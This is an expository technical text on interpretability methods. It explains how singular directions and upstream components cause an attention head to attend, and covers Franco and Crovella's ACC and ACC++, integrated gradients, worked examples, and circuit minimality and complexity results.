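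To measure sparsity, they took the average absolute size of the terms, squared it, and divided by the average of the squared terms. The result is 1 if all the terms have the same size, and 1/64 if only one of 64 terms is nonzero. They applied this to Pythia-160M, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout its training. Using an IOI sentence in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew as the prompt, they measured 12 heads that earlier research had linked to this task. Early in training the terms were similar in size. As training went on, a few came to dominate, and the curve resembled the toy model's.

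Franco and colleagues tested whether a few very large singular values could produce the same pattern without any alignment. When they rotated the singular directions at random and kept the singular values unchanged, the decline in the measure disappeared. So the sparsity comes from a match between the token vectors and these particular directions. In several heads, the largest terms belonged to some of the smallest singular values.

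So we can't shorten the list of candidates by keeping only the directions with the largest singular values. Sanyal and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments on RoBERTa-base, a language model whose heads also have 64 dimensions. They ranked directions either by singular value alone or by singular value combined with how much real tokens vary along the two directions. After they deleted the lowest-ranked directions from four of the middle layers, the model scored 20.7 on a reading test with the first ranking and 59.8 with the second, even though the first kept about ten more directions per head. A direction along which all tokens have the same value doesn't affect the attention weights, however large its singular value is.

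Franco and colleagues also counted the directions needed to rebuild relative attention. The count is the smallest number of terms whose sum is at least the total. In Pythia-160M it fell during training, and for these heads it typically ended between 1 and 4. In GPT-2 small, on 128 IOI prompts, the count varied between heads but was small in most cases.

A low count is weaker evidence than the rotation test, because terms can be negative. Suppose the 64 terms were random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum would typically be about 8 away from zero, and the four or five largest terms would be enough to reach a sum of 8. A count of 4 is therefore informative only if the total is large compared with the individual terms. The Pythia figures also come from a single prompt.

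In 2024, Franco and Crovella counted directions in GPT-2 small, using the raw score instead of relative attention and 256 IOI prompts. The number was usually 20 or less and often 2 or 3. Results were similar on 256 excerpts from The Pile, a large collection of general text, so the sparsity isn't specific to the IOI task. The same directions also recurred across prompts. Head (8, 6), which helps the name movers avoid the repeated name, relied on about six of them. When a head was not attending to a pair, it also used a small and consistent set of directions, but the set was completely different.

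Not every head is sparse. Head (4, 11), which attends to the preceding token, mostly used a single direction, whereas head (3, 0), which detects repeated tokens, used a broad range of them. Franco and Crovella explain that detecting identical tokens requires comparing them in all respects. Such a head may have no small subspace to find. Some of the Pythia heads also remained less sparse than others, perhaps because their attention depends on more features.

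If features align with singular directions, the decomposition will be sparse, but a sparse decomposition doesn't prove that they align. Franco and colleagues concede that some singular directions may match a direction overrepresented among the features rather than any particular feature. They did not examine features in real models directly, and rely on earlier studies that found interpretable content along singular directions. We can search for a cause without perfect alignment, because we can recompute the attention weight after any removal and see whether the head still attends. But if a feature is spread over ten singular directions, we have to remove ten dimensions instead of one, and none of the ten will be easy to interpret on its own.

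## First method: choose the directions, then the components

Given a fixed list of singular directions, one can first find the few that account for the attention, then find the components that wrote most along them. Franco and Crovella published an approximate version of this two-stage search in 2024 and a version with a guarantee, attention-causal communication (ACC), in 2025. Both use only the vectors from one run of the model on one prompt.

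### The 2024 rule: discard the terms that cancel

When a head in GPT-2 small attends to a token pair, a few of the 64 terms of the score are typically large and positive, and the rest are a mix of positive and negative. Franco and Crovella (2024) define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is at most zero, and the signal as the remaining terms. They contrast this with earlier work in which researchers picked one or two singular directions by hand.

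Suppose the terms are 12, 7, 3, 1, −2 and −4, which add up to a score of 17. We find the noise by adding terms from the most negative upwards. The running sum goes −4, −6, −5, −2, and adding the 7 would raise it above zero, to 5. So the noise is −4, −2, 1 and 3, and the signal is 12 and 7. The signal adds up to 19, which is 2 more than the score because the noise adds up to −2. Signal terms are always positive, since a zero or negative term could join the noise without raising its sum.

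This rule produced the 2024 counts of directions, which were usually 20 or fewer on the 256 IOI prompts. The name mover (9, 9) used more directions than most of the heads examined closely. Twelve of its directions each appeared in the signal at least 100 times.

The second stage measures how much an upstream component c wrote along the signal directions. If S is the set of those directions, the contributions are

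contribution to the destination = Σ_{k in S} √σ_k (u_k·o_{c,d})

contribution to the source = Σ_{k in S} √σ_k (v_k·o_{c,s})

The square root divides the singular value equally between the two sides. Reversing both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged, so Franco and Crovella choose the sign that makes x_d·u_k positive. For a signal term, v_k·x_s is then also positive, so a positive contribution means that the component pushed the token in the direction that raises the score.

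They applied this only to upstream attention heads and left the MLPs for later work. For each token, they kept the smallest set of heads whose contributions added up to at least 70% of the total.

Restricting the sum to S revealed heads that noise had obscured when the sum ran over all 64 directions. Head (8, 6) now stood out for both (10, 0) and (9, 9), and heads (7, 3) and (7, 9) became visible for (9, 9). These are three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as important to the name movers' queries.

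The contribution formula is only an estimate, because it ignores what the other token contains. Suppose two signal directions both have a singular value of 4, and the source token extends 5 along v_1 but only 1 along v_2. Component P writes 1 along u_1, and component Q writes 2 along u_2. By the formula, P contributes 2 and Q contributes 4. But P added 1 × 4 × 5 = 20 to the score and Q added 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so the formula ranks them in the wrong order.

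A more serious problem is that the rule tries to explain the score, and a high score doesn't by itself make a head attend. Consider a head with three directions whose terms are as follows:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attended source | 40 | 10 | −10 | 40 |
| Every other source | 40 | 0 | −10 | 30 |

The noise rule discards directions 2 and 3, whose terms cancel, and keeps direction 1. But direction 1 adds 40 to every source's score, so it has no effect on the attention weights. The head attends more to the attended source than to the others entirely because of direction 2, which the rule discards. The rule also fails when a head attends to a pair whose score is negative but higher than all the others. The terms then sum to less than zero, so the rule counts them all as noise.

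Franco and Crovella themselves thought the rule was perhaps too permissive. They suggested that a better one might take advantage of a head's tendency to reuse the same directions. They also pointed out that the rule ignores strongly negative terms, which seemed to matter for when a head does not fire.

### Relative attention

ACC replaces the score with relative attention, which compares the attended source with its competitors:

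r = score(d, s) − (1/(d − 1)) Σ_{j≠s} score(d, j)

where d in the fraction is the number of source positions. With x̄ again the mean of the other source vectors, this equals x_d^T Ω (x_s − x̄), so r is linear in the destination vector and in the source vectors, and it splits by component and by direction just as the score does. Anything that adds the same amount to all the scores drops out. In the table above, the three directions contribute 0, 10 and 0 to relative attention, which correctly singles out direction 2.

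Franco and colleagues give another reason to prefer the difference between scores. A head attends to a source by scoring it higher than the alternatives, so alignment with features should produce few large terms in that difference, but not necessarily in the score itself.

Relative attention is useful for finding causes because it puts a ceiling on the attention weight. To see this, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential for s:

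weight(d, s) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠s} exp((score(d, j) − score(d, s))/√R))

The sum contains d − 1 exponentials, and the average of their exponents is −r/√R. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least (d − 1) exp(−r/√R). Therefore

weight(d, s) ≤ 1 / (1 + (d − 1) exp(−r/√R))

If r is zero or negative, the exponential on the right is at least 1, so the denominator is at least d and the weight is at most 1/d. Removing enough content to bring r down to zero therefore guarantees that the weight is no higher than the uniform share, 1/d.

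The converse is false. Take √R = 1 and four sources with scores of 0, 2, −5 and −5, and let the first be s. The other scores average −2.67, so r is 2.67. But the second source receives most of the attention, and s has a weight of only 0.12, less than half the uniform share. The two very low scores pull down the average, although their sources hardly compete with s at all. (With only two sources, the average consists of a single score, the bound is exact, and the converse does hold.)

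### The steps of ACC

The poster by Franco and Crovella outlines the algorithm. For a destination-side answer it goes as follows:

1. Compute r. If it is zero or negative, the weight is already at most 1/d and there is nothing to explain.
2. Split r by direction into the terms r_k = (x_d·u_k) σ_k (v_k·(x_s − x̄)). Take the fewest directions whose terms add up to at least r. They span the subspace C.
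3. Within C, compute each upstream component's share, r_c = Σ_{k in C} (o_{c,d}·u_k) σ_k (v_k·(x_s − x̄)).
4. Take the fewest components whose shares add up to at least r. They form the set M.

Step 2 applies the 2024 noise rule to relative attention. If the chosen terms add up to at least r, the remaining terms add up to at most zero, so choosing as few terms as possible means leaving out as many as possible. The 2025 method differs from the 2024 one in the quantity it splits. Step 3 also uses the exact contribution, including what the sources contain, whereas the earlier formula used only √σ_k.

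For a source-side answer, steps 1 and 2 stay the same, and the share of a component becomes

r_c = Σ_{k in C} (x_d·u_k) σ_k (v_k·(o_{c,s} − ō_c))

where ō_c is the mean of what component c wrote into the other sources. A component that wrote the same vector into every source gets a share of zero, as it should. Both answers use the same pairs of directions, with the u_k for the destination and the v_k for the sources, but the components in M can be completely different.

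Steps 2 and 4 both find the smallest set of numbers, from a given list, whose sum reaches a given total. An exact solution is to sort the list and add the numbers from the largest down until the sum reaches the total. This works because no set of m numbers from the list can have a larger sum than the m largest, so if the m largest fall short, every other set of m does too. Finding a set that adds up to exactly r would be much harder. For head (9, 9) in GPT-2 small, ACC sorts 64 numbers to find the directions and 118 to find the components.

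After the removal, relative attention is r minus the shares of the components in M. Those shares add up to at least r, so the result is zero or negative, and by the bound the weight is at most 1/d. This proves the causal claim, whether or not the directions correspond to anything meaningful and regardless of how small M and C are. Removing everything would also satisfy the claim, so a small answer is much more informative than a large one.

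On the destination side, the constant c_d from the query bias supplies part of the terms in step 2, but no upstream component wrote it. If that part is large, even the sum of all the positive shares may fall short of r, and then no choice of M within this C will satisfy step 4.

The sorting argument also applies only to each step separately. Step 2 fixes C without considering how many components wrote into it, so the final pair of M and C may not be the smallest possible.

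Some evidence suggests that the terms in step 2 track the features a head responds to. In their toy model, where the features are known, Franco and colleagues found that stronger features in the two tokens went with larger corresponding terms of relative attention. By the end of training, a single term dominated when only one pair of relevant features was present. When no such pair was present, the terms were much more even in size, so step 2 would have needed more of them.

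### A worked example

Let √R = 1, and suppose the destination token has four source positions, the first of which is the target. Three upstream components, A, B and E, wrote to the destination. Only the target has content along v_1 and only the fourth source has content along v_2, so writing along u_1 changes only the target's score and writing along u_2 changes only the fourth source's score.

| | Target | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Share of r |
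|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A along direction 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B along direction 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E along direction 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B along direction 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
| Score | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 5.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | below 0.001 | |

The other three scores average −2, so r is 3.5 + 2 = 5.5. The bound allows a weight of up to 0.99 for this r, and the actual weight is 0.94.

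Direction 1's term is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, and direction 2's is 2. Direction 1 alone doesn't reach 5.5, so C needs both. Within C, A has a share of 3, B has a share of 1 + 2 = 3, and E has a share of −0.5. A alone is not enough, but A and B have shares that add up to 6. ACC therefore returns M = {A, B} and a two-dimensional C.

When we subtract what A and B wrote into C, the target's score is −0.5 and the other sources' scores are 0. Relative attention is then −0.5, and the weight on the target is 0.17, below the uniform share of 0.25.

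But direction 2 has little to do with why the head attends to the target. B's output along it lowered source 4's score by 6. Without that output, source 4 would have had a score of 0 and a weight of only 0.03, and the target would still have had a weight of 0.92. B still gets a credit of 2 for it, more than a third of r, because lowering any one of three scores by 6 lowers their average by 2. Removing A's and B's outputs along only direction 1 would have reduced the target's weight to 0.23, although r would still have been 1.5.

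A and B look equally important by the same credit, with 3 each, but removing only A's output from C lowers the weight on the target to 0.45, while removing only B's lowers it to 0.80.

### What the linear measure costs

In general, a component that lowers another source's score by some amount gets that amount divided by d − 1 as its share of r, whether or not that source would otherwise have drawn much attention. This can also make a component's share far too small. Suppose there are 101 sources, again with √R = 1. The target has a score of 8 and all the others have 0, but one of them would also have had 8 if a component G had not lowered it. The weight on the target is 0.97, and without G it would be 0.49. G's share of r is 8/100 = 0.08, or 1% of the total, so ACC would normally reach the required sum without including it. The answer would still be valid, since removing other content also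 stops the attention, but it would leave out G's role in keeping attention off the other source.

The extra removal can also be considerable at realistic sizes. In the earlier example, the name mover gives "Mary" a weight of 0.59 among 14 source positions. If the other 13 sources all have the same score, r is about 23, which is also how far the score of "Mary" must fall to bring its weight down to the uniform share. If six of those 13 instead have scores 40 lower than the other seven, and "Mary" still has a weight of 0.59, the necessary fall is still about 23 but r is 37. ACC then has to collect directions and components until they account for all 37.

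Franco and colleagues made the same criticism of ACC in 2026. They write that relative attention typically requires more upstream components, more directions, or both, than the change in attention weight does, and that the extra ones add noise to the signals.

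## Second method: choose component and direction together

ACC fixes the directions before it considers any component, and it measures both with relative attention. Its 2026 successor, which Franco and colleagues call ACC++, instead selects component–direction pairs and recomputes the actual attention weight after every removal. Each pair is what one upstream component wrote along one singular direction.

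### A row for every pair

We first list every pair of an upstream component and a singular direction. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 upstream components: the embedding, 11 × 12 = 132 heads and 11 MLPs. With 64 singular directions, that makes 144 × 64 = 9,216 pairs. The name mover (9, 9) has 118 upstream components, so it has 7,552 pairs.

Next we build a contribution matrix Γ, with one row for each pair and one column for each source position. The entry Γ_ij is the amount that pair i adds to the score of source j, divided by √R so that we can apply the softmax directly. If pair i consists of component c and direction k, the entry for a destination-side search is

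Γ_ij = (o_{c,d}·u_k) σ_k (v_k·x_j) / √R

and for a source-side search it is

Γ_ij = (x_d·u_k) σ_k (v_k·o_{c,j}) / √R

For a last-layer head and the 14-token sentence about Mary and John, Γ has 9,216 × 14 = 129,024 entries, and computing them all takes a few matrix products.

The rows of Γ must add up to the head's scores, again divided by √R. It is worth checking this before going on, because a forgotten component or a wrong layer norm factor will show up as a mismatch. (In a model with query and key biases, the sum also has to include the constants we folded into the token vectors, and in a rotary model all the vectors are the rotated ones.)

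Removing a pair now means subtracting its row from the scores. This has the same effect on the head as removing the component's output along that direction from the destination vector or from all the source vectors. In the earlier example where component A wrote (4, −3) into all three source tokens, A's two rows are (80, 80, 80) and (−15, −15, −15) before the division by √R. We can subtract either row without changing any attention weight.

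We still need an order in which to remove the pairs. Removing each pair on its own and ranking the pairs by how far the attention weight falls, largest fall first, works badly when the head attends strongly. Suppose ten pairs each add 3 to the target's score and the three other sources score 0. The target then has a score of 30 and a weight of almost exactly 1. Removing any one of the ten pairs lowers the score to 27, but the weight is still almost exactly 1, so every pair appears useless.

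### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a function measures how fast its output changes with a small change in each input. For a linear function, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly what that input contributed. For other functions this can fail, because the function may be flat at the point where we measure the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. When x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its gradient at 2 is zero, so the method attributes none of the rise to x.

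Their solution, integrated gradients, is to choose a starting point x′, called the baseline, and move from it to the actual input x in a straight line. The attribution of input i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫_0^1 ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise.

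The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the two ends of the line. Integrating the gradient along a curved path can give different attributions with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. They used the method to find which pixels or words had led to a network's prediction, and ACC++ uses it to find which pairs led to an attention weight.

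### The attribution of a pair

Here the inputs are the pairs, and we scale all of them by the same factor t. At t = 0 every score is zero, so the head gives each source a weight of 1/d. At t = 1 we have the actual scores. Let p_j(t) be the weight on source j when the factor is t.

If we raise the target's score slightly, its weight p_s grows at the rate p_s(1 − p_s). If we raise the score of another source j, p_s changes at the rate −p_s p_j, so a competitor matters more the more attention it has. Pair i adds Γ_ij to the score of each source j, so its total effect on p_s is

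p_s(1 − p_s) Γ_is − Σ_{j≠s} p_s p_j Γ_ij = p_s (Γ_is − Σ_j p_j Γ_ij)

where the last sum includes the target. Integrating over the path gives the attribution that Franco and colleagues use:

IG_i = ∫_0^1 p_s(t) (Γ_is − Σ_j p_j(t) Γ_ij) dt

The subtracted sum is the average of what the pair adds to each source's score, weighted by the attention that source has at that point of the path. A pair that adds 5 to every score therefore gets an attribution of zero, and a pair that adds 5 to both the target and the only other source with substantial attention gets a very small attribution.

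Relative attention also subtracts an average, but it takes an unweighted average over all the other sources. The two measures rank the pairs identically at the start of the path, because all the weights are still equal. Further along, the weights of low-scoring sources shrink, so these sources count for less in the other measure, while relative attention still counts them in full.

The formula becomes simpler to code if we do the integral first. Define one number per source,

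h_j = ∫_0^1 p_s(t) ([j = s] − p_j(t)) dt

where [j = s] is 1 for the target and 0 for the other sources. Then IG_i = Σ_j h_j Γ_ij. The h_j depend only on the head's scores, so one matrix product gives the attributions of all 9,216 pairs.

Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with the trapezoidal rule and 64 steps, computing the softmax at evenly spaced values of t and joining the results with straight lines. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output and adding steps if the two disagree. Here the sum should equal the attention weight minus 1/d.

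### Removing pairs until the head stops attending

The rest of the algorithm is a short loop:

1. Add up the rows of Γ to get the scores.
2. Compute the attributions and sort the pairs from highest to lowest.
3. Subtract the row of the highest remaining pair from the scores and recompute the softmax.
4. If the weight on s is below the threshold τ, stop and return the removed pairs. Otherwise go back to step 3.

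This algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the option that looks best at each step and never reconsiders it. It also keeps the attributions fixed throughout, even though each removal changes the scores they depend on. Franco and colleagues found that recomputing the attributions after every removal produced worse circuits.

Without bias constants, the loop always reaches the threshold. Once it has removed every row, the scores are all zero and the weight is 1/d, which is below τ = k/d for any k above 1. In GPT-2 small, the constant from the query bias remains and could in principle keep the weight above τ.

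We can apply this to the example on which we tried ACC, where the target has a weight of 0.94. Γ has four nonzero rows:

- A along direction 1: (3, 0, 0, 0)
- B along direction 1: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- E along direction 1: (−0.5, 0, 0, 0)
- B along direction 2: (0, 0, 0, −6)

The integral gives h = (0.172, −0.079, −0.079, −0.015). Each point added to the target's score raises the attribution by 0.172, and each point added to the score of source 2 or 3 lowers it by 0.079. A point added to source 4's score lowers it by only 0.015, because that source receives little attention from early on the path. A's attribution is 3 × 0.172 = 0.52, and B's along direction 2 is (−6) × (−0.015) = 0.09.

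| Pair | Share of relative attention | Attribution | Target's weight after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direction 1 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| B, direction 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| B, direction 2 | 2 | 0.09 | |
| E, direction 1 | −0.5 | −0.09 | |

The attributions add up to 0.69, which is 0.94 minus the uniform share of 0.25. B's credit is higher for direction 2 than for direction 1 under relative attention, but lower under the attributions.

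With a threshold of 0.5, the loop stops after removing one pair, A along direction 1. With a threshold of 0.375, or 1.5/d, it also removes B along direction 1. Both results use only one direction, while ACC required two because relative attention is still 1.5 after these removals, even though the weight on the target has fallen below the uniform share.

The attributions also give the right answer in the earlier case where a source had a relative attention of 2.67 but received less than the uniform share of attention. They sum to 0.12 − 0.25 = −0.13, so the pairs together reduced attention to that source.

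The two methods also return different kinds of answer. ACC removes everything that the components in M wrote into C. ACC++ removes individual pairs of component and direction, so in the example B loses what it wrote along direction 1 and keeps what it wrote along direction 2. The removed pairs still give a set of components and a subspace, but ACC++ may remove only part of what those components wrote into that subspace.

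The search takes little compute because the model runs only once and each removal involves just one row of Γ and one softmax. Franco and colleagues traced whole prompts by repeating the search for many heads and token pairs. Tracing a prompt took 5 to 10 seconds for GPT-2 small on a machine with 28 processor cores, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on a data-centre GPU.

### Credit depends on the starting point

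Different baselines and paths give different attributions. Common baselines include a vector of zeros, the average input, and samples from the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and concludes that none is free of assumptions, so a result can be interpreted only relative to the baseline and path used.

The path in ACC++ starts from all-zero scores. This is reasonable because removing every pair would produce the same state, and it doesn't require a second prompt. But the path shrinks all the pairs together, in fixed proportion, whereas the loop removes them one at a time, so the attributions can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a pair.

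For example, removing B's output along direction 2 by itself lowers the target's weight only from 0.94 to 0.92, yet that output's attribution is 0.09. More than four fifths of this attribution comes from the first 30% of the path, where the scores are small and source 4 still competes with the target.

The error can also be an underestimate. In the earlier example, component G got only 1% of the relative attention, although it kept one of 100 rivals from matching the target's score. Integrated gradients also undervalue G, attributing 0.0096 to it and 0.96 to the content that raised the target's score by 8. At every point of the path, G's contribution cancels the content that would have raised the rival's score, so that score never rises above those of the other 99 sources.

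These ranking errors can make the loop remove more pairs than necessary or miss a component that matters, but they can't make it stop too early, because it checks the actual attention weight each time. Removing the pairs it lists will therefore still stop the head from attending.

### The answer may not be the smallest

ACC++ aims for a small set of pairs but does not guarantee the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several degrees of minimality for circuits, two of which are useful here. A circuit is subset-minimal if it stops meeting its requirement whenever we remove one or more of its parts. It is cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer parts meets the requirement. The paper's toy example is a logic circuit that should output x_2. One gate computes x_1 and another computes "x_1 or x_2 but not both". Together they can produce x_2, but neither can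 alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. A third gate computes x_2 by itself, so the pair is not cardinally minimal.

The greedy loop can fail to meet even the weaker of these standards. Suppose that, in the worked example, A instead adds 5.3 to the target's score, a new component, H, adds 0.7, and B still lowers source 4 by 6. The attributions are 0.58 for A, 0.083 for B and 0.077 for H. With a threshold of 0.375, the loop removes A, then B, then H, and the weight falls to 0.50, 0.40 and finally 0.25. The loop returns all three pairs, but it includes B only because B's attribution was slightly too high, which put it ahead of H. Removing only A and H would have lowered the weight to 0.33, which is already below the threshold.

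A second pass could catch this particular mistake by putting each removed pair back and leaving it there if the weight stays below τ. Finding the smallest possible set is much harder, since 9,216 pairs have 2^9,216 subsets.

### Where the trace stops at an MLP

ACC++ treats MLPs like any other upstream component when it lists the pairs, so it can identify an MLP as the source of the content that made a head attend. However, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't trace which earlier components caused the MLP to write that content. If the pair comes from an attention head, one can run the search again to find why that head attended where it did. An MLP has no attention weight to explain, and because it is nonlinear, its output does not split into one term for each component that wrote to its input.

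## Trading the number of dimensions against the number of components

Franco and Crovella want both the set M of components and the subspace C to be as small as possible, but there may be no choice that minimizes both for a given head. For example, one component may write along many directions, while several others write along the same direction.

The usual standard for conflicting goals is Pareto optimality. An answer is Pareto-optimal if every valid answer with fewer dimensions or fewer components has more of the other. A head can have several Pareto-optimal answers, and the problem as stated gives no reason to prefer one of them.

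### An example where the order of selection matters

Suppose a destination token has 14 source positions, and let √R = 1. Four upstream components wrote to the destination, and what they wrote affects only the target's score. The other 13 sources score 0, so the target's score equals its relative attention:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
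| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

The target has a weight of 0.97. Removing entries that add up to at least 6 reduces relative attention to zero or below, so the head stops attending.

If we choose directions first, direction 1 is enough, since its column adds up to 6, but A, B and E contribute 2 each, so we need all three components. If we choose components first, A is enough, since its row adds up to 6, but we then need all three of its directions. Removing what A and B wrote along directions 1 and 2 is a third answer, but we don't find it with either order.

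| Removed | Components | Dimensions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and E along direction 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B along directions 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A along directions 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three answers are Pareto-optimal. One component with two directions removes at most 4, and so do two components with one direction.

Each answer removes three component–direction pairs (B wrote nothing along direction 2), so counting pairs doesn't distinguish them, nor does it rule out wasteful answers. Any three of the five positive entries add up to 6, so there are ten such sets. One of them, A along directions 2 and 3 and B along direction 1, uses two components and three dimensions, although A alone would be enough with the same three dimensions.

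### What ACC and ACC++ minimise

ACC prioritizes using few dimensions, so here it returns A, B and E with a one-dimensional C. However, it scores a direction by its total over all upstream components, including those that lowered the attention, so it can miss the smallest subspace. Suppose F had written its −4 along direction 1 instead of direction 4. Relative attention would still be 6, but the first three columns would each add up to 2. ACC would then take all three directions and find that removing A is enough. It would return three dimensions, even though removing A, B and E along direction 1 alone would still work.

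ACC++ looks for a small set of pairs, each made up of a component and a direction, but doesn't separately limit the number of components or directions. Franco and colleagues describe it as searching over individual signals instead of for a subspace. Nine pairs might come from three components that all wrote along the same three directions, or from nine components that each wrote along a different one. In the first table, the five positive pairs have identical attributions, so the result depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

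One could instead put an explicit price on each count and minimise

cost = a × (number of components) + b × (number of dimensions)

among all removals that bring the weight below τ. The ratio b/a is the exchange rate, the number of extra components one would accept to save one dimension. In the example the three answers cost 3a + b, 2a + 2b and a + 3b. If b is larger than a, the one-dimensional answer wins, and if b is smaller, the single component wins. The middle answer never wins outright, and only ties with the others when the prices are equal. This is a general weakness of adding up prices, which can pass over Pareto-optimal answers that lie between two extremes. Capping one count and minimising the other avoids it. With a cap of two dimensions, the fewest components is two.

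How many extra dimensions to accept in exchange for removing one component depends on what the answer is for. In circuit tracing, each attention head in M leads to a further search for why that head attended where it did, so it is more important to keep the number of components small. Keeping the number of dimensions small matters more when people have to work out what a signal means.

Neither ACC nor ACC++ uses such a penalty, and no published method seems to apply one to this problem. Some methods optimise masks over a head's singular directions, but they are designed to find directions that matter to a task, not the cause of a single attention decision.

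### How the threshold changes the trade

With k = 2.5 and 14 sources, τ is 0.18. Removing two of the positive pairs in the example leaves the target with a score of 2 and a weight of 0.36, which is still above τ, so we have to remove a third. If we counted the head as attending only when the weight is above one half, removing two pairs would be enough. The Pareto-optimal answers would then be one component with two dimensions and two components with one dimension. So τ affects which trade-offs are available as well as how much we have to remove.

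Franco and colleagues report that lower values of k produce larger circuits. They used k = 2.5 for the IOI task in English and k = 1.5 for a version in several languages, so the circuit sizes for the two tasks are not directly comparable.

In ACC++, lowering the threshold τ can only add to the set of removed pairs, because the order of removal is fixed in advance and the loop goes further down the same list. Varying τ therefore shows how quickly the answer grows, but it can't reveal a different answer of the same size.

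### Finding pairs that did not need to go

The greedy loop can remove more pairs than necessary. We can check for this by putting each removed pair back and recomputing the softmax. Removing a pair was necessary, given the other removals, only if the weight on the target returns to τ or above when the pair is put back.

The last pair the loop removed always passes this test, because the weight was still at least τ just before that removal. ACC++ therefore guarantees that one pair is necessary, but not that the others are. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call this property quasi-minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

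If the test is repeated until no more pairs can go back, every remaining pair is necessary given the others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this stronger property local minimality. For 20 removed pairs, repeating the test takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 softmax computations, which is negligible compared with running the model.

A locally minimal set can still contain unnecessary pairs, because it may be possible to remove two pairs together but not either one alone. In one version of the paper's logic circuit, the gate for x_2 comes with two copies of a gate for x_1 that cancel each other. Deleting one copy breaks the circuit, but deleting both leaves a smaller circuit that works.

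The same can happen with attention. Suppose that after a removal the target scores 0 and its two rivals score 2 and −6, so the target's weight is 0.12. Two of the removed pairs each lower the first rival's score by 4 and raise the second's by 4. Putting either pair back brings both rivals to −2 and raises the target's weight to 0.79, so removing each one seems necessary. But putting both back brings the rivals to −6 and 2, and the target's weight is 0.12 again.

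*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that if the requirement is monotonic, a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit, from which no group of parts can be removed. A requirement is monotonic if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The corresponding condition for our problem is that removing more pairs never restores the attention. This condition fails in the first table, where removing A, B and E along direction 1 leaves the target with a score of 0. If we also remove F's −4, the score rises to 4 and the weight to 0.81.

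The test also counts only pairs of a component and a direction. If A and B both wrote along directions 1 and 2, putting back one of the four pairs would change neither the number of components nor the number of dimensions. To use one fewer dimension, one has to put back all the pairs along one direction together, and to use one fewer component, all the pairs from that component.

### Several smallest answers

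A set that passes every such test may not be the only one of its size that does. In the first table, each of the ten sets of three pairs is as small as possible, and every pair in a set is necessary given the other two. But no pair belongs to all ten sets, and each of the five positive pairs appears in six.

Removing any of these sets stops the attention, so the causal claim holds for each of them. But a component outside the chosen set may still have mattered. If ACC++ returned A along its three directions, it would leave out B and E, although each added as much along direction 1 as A did. ACC++ could also return different sets for two prompts on which the head does the same thing, because a near-tie was resolved differently.

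To check whether a returned pair was replaceable, we can forbid it and run the search again. If the new answer has the same size, another pair could have taken its place. Putting a pair back, by contrast, tests whether we needed it given the rest of the set.

### How hard it is to find the smallest answer

Adolfi and colleagues studied the difficulty of many circuit-finding problems for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of feedforward layers. The closest to ours is bounded local circuit ablation, where we are given a network, one input and a number u, and must find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and finding one would show that P = NP.

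The problem remains hard under a finer measure of difficulty, even when the depth of the network, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the number of removed neurons are all small. Finding the smallest set is also hard to approximate, even to within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum. However, they found efficient algorithms for quasi-minimal versions of two related problems. They suggest that this is why popular heuristics often find interesting circuits that still contain superfluous parts.

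These proofs don't carry over directly to a single attention head. Their units are individual neurons, and the effect of removing a neuron passes through further nonlinear layers. In our problem, each pair contributes a fixed row of numbers to the scores, and the only nonlinear step is one softmax. Adolfi and colleagues apply their results to transformers because transformers contain feedforward blocks, but only for neuron-level searches.

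For the problem with two counts, though, we can show hardness directly, even with relative attention in place of the softmax. Take a table like the first one in which every entry is 0 or 1, and ask for k components and k directions whose entries add up to k². This is possible only if the table contains a k-by-k block of ones, and deciding whether such a block exists is a classic NP-complete problem. (One extra component that writes a suitable negative amount along a spare direction makes the total relative attention equal k².)

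The proof needs tables of unlimited size, but a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 directions. There are 43,744 ways to choose one, two or three of them. For each choice, sorting the 118 component shares of head (9, 9) gives the fewest components that reach the required total. An ordinary computer can try every choice quickly, so if three dimensions are enough, one can find the exact trade-off under relative attention.

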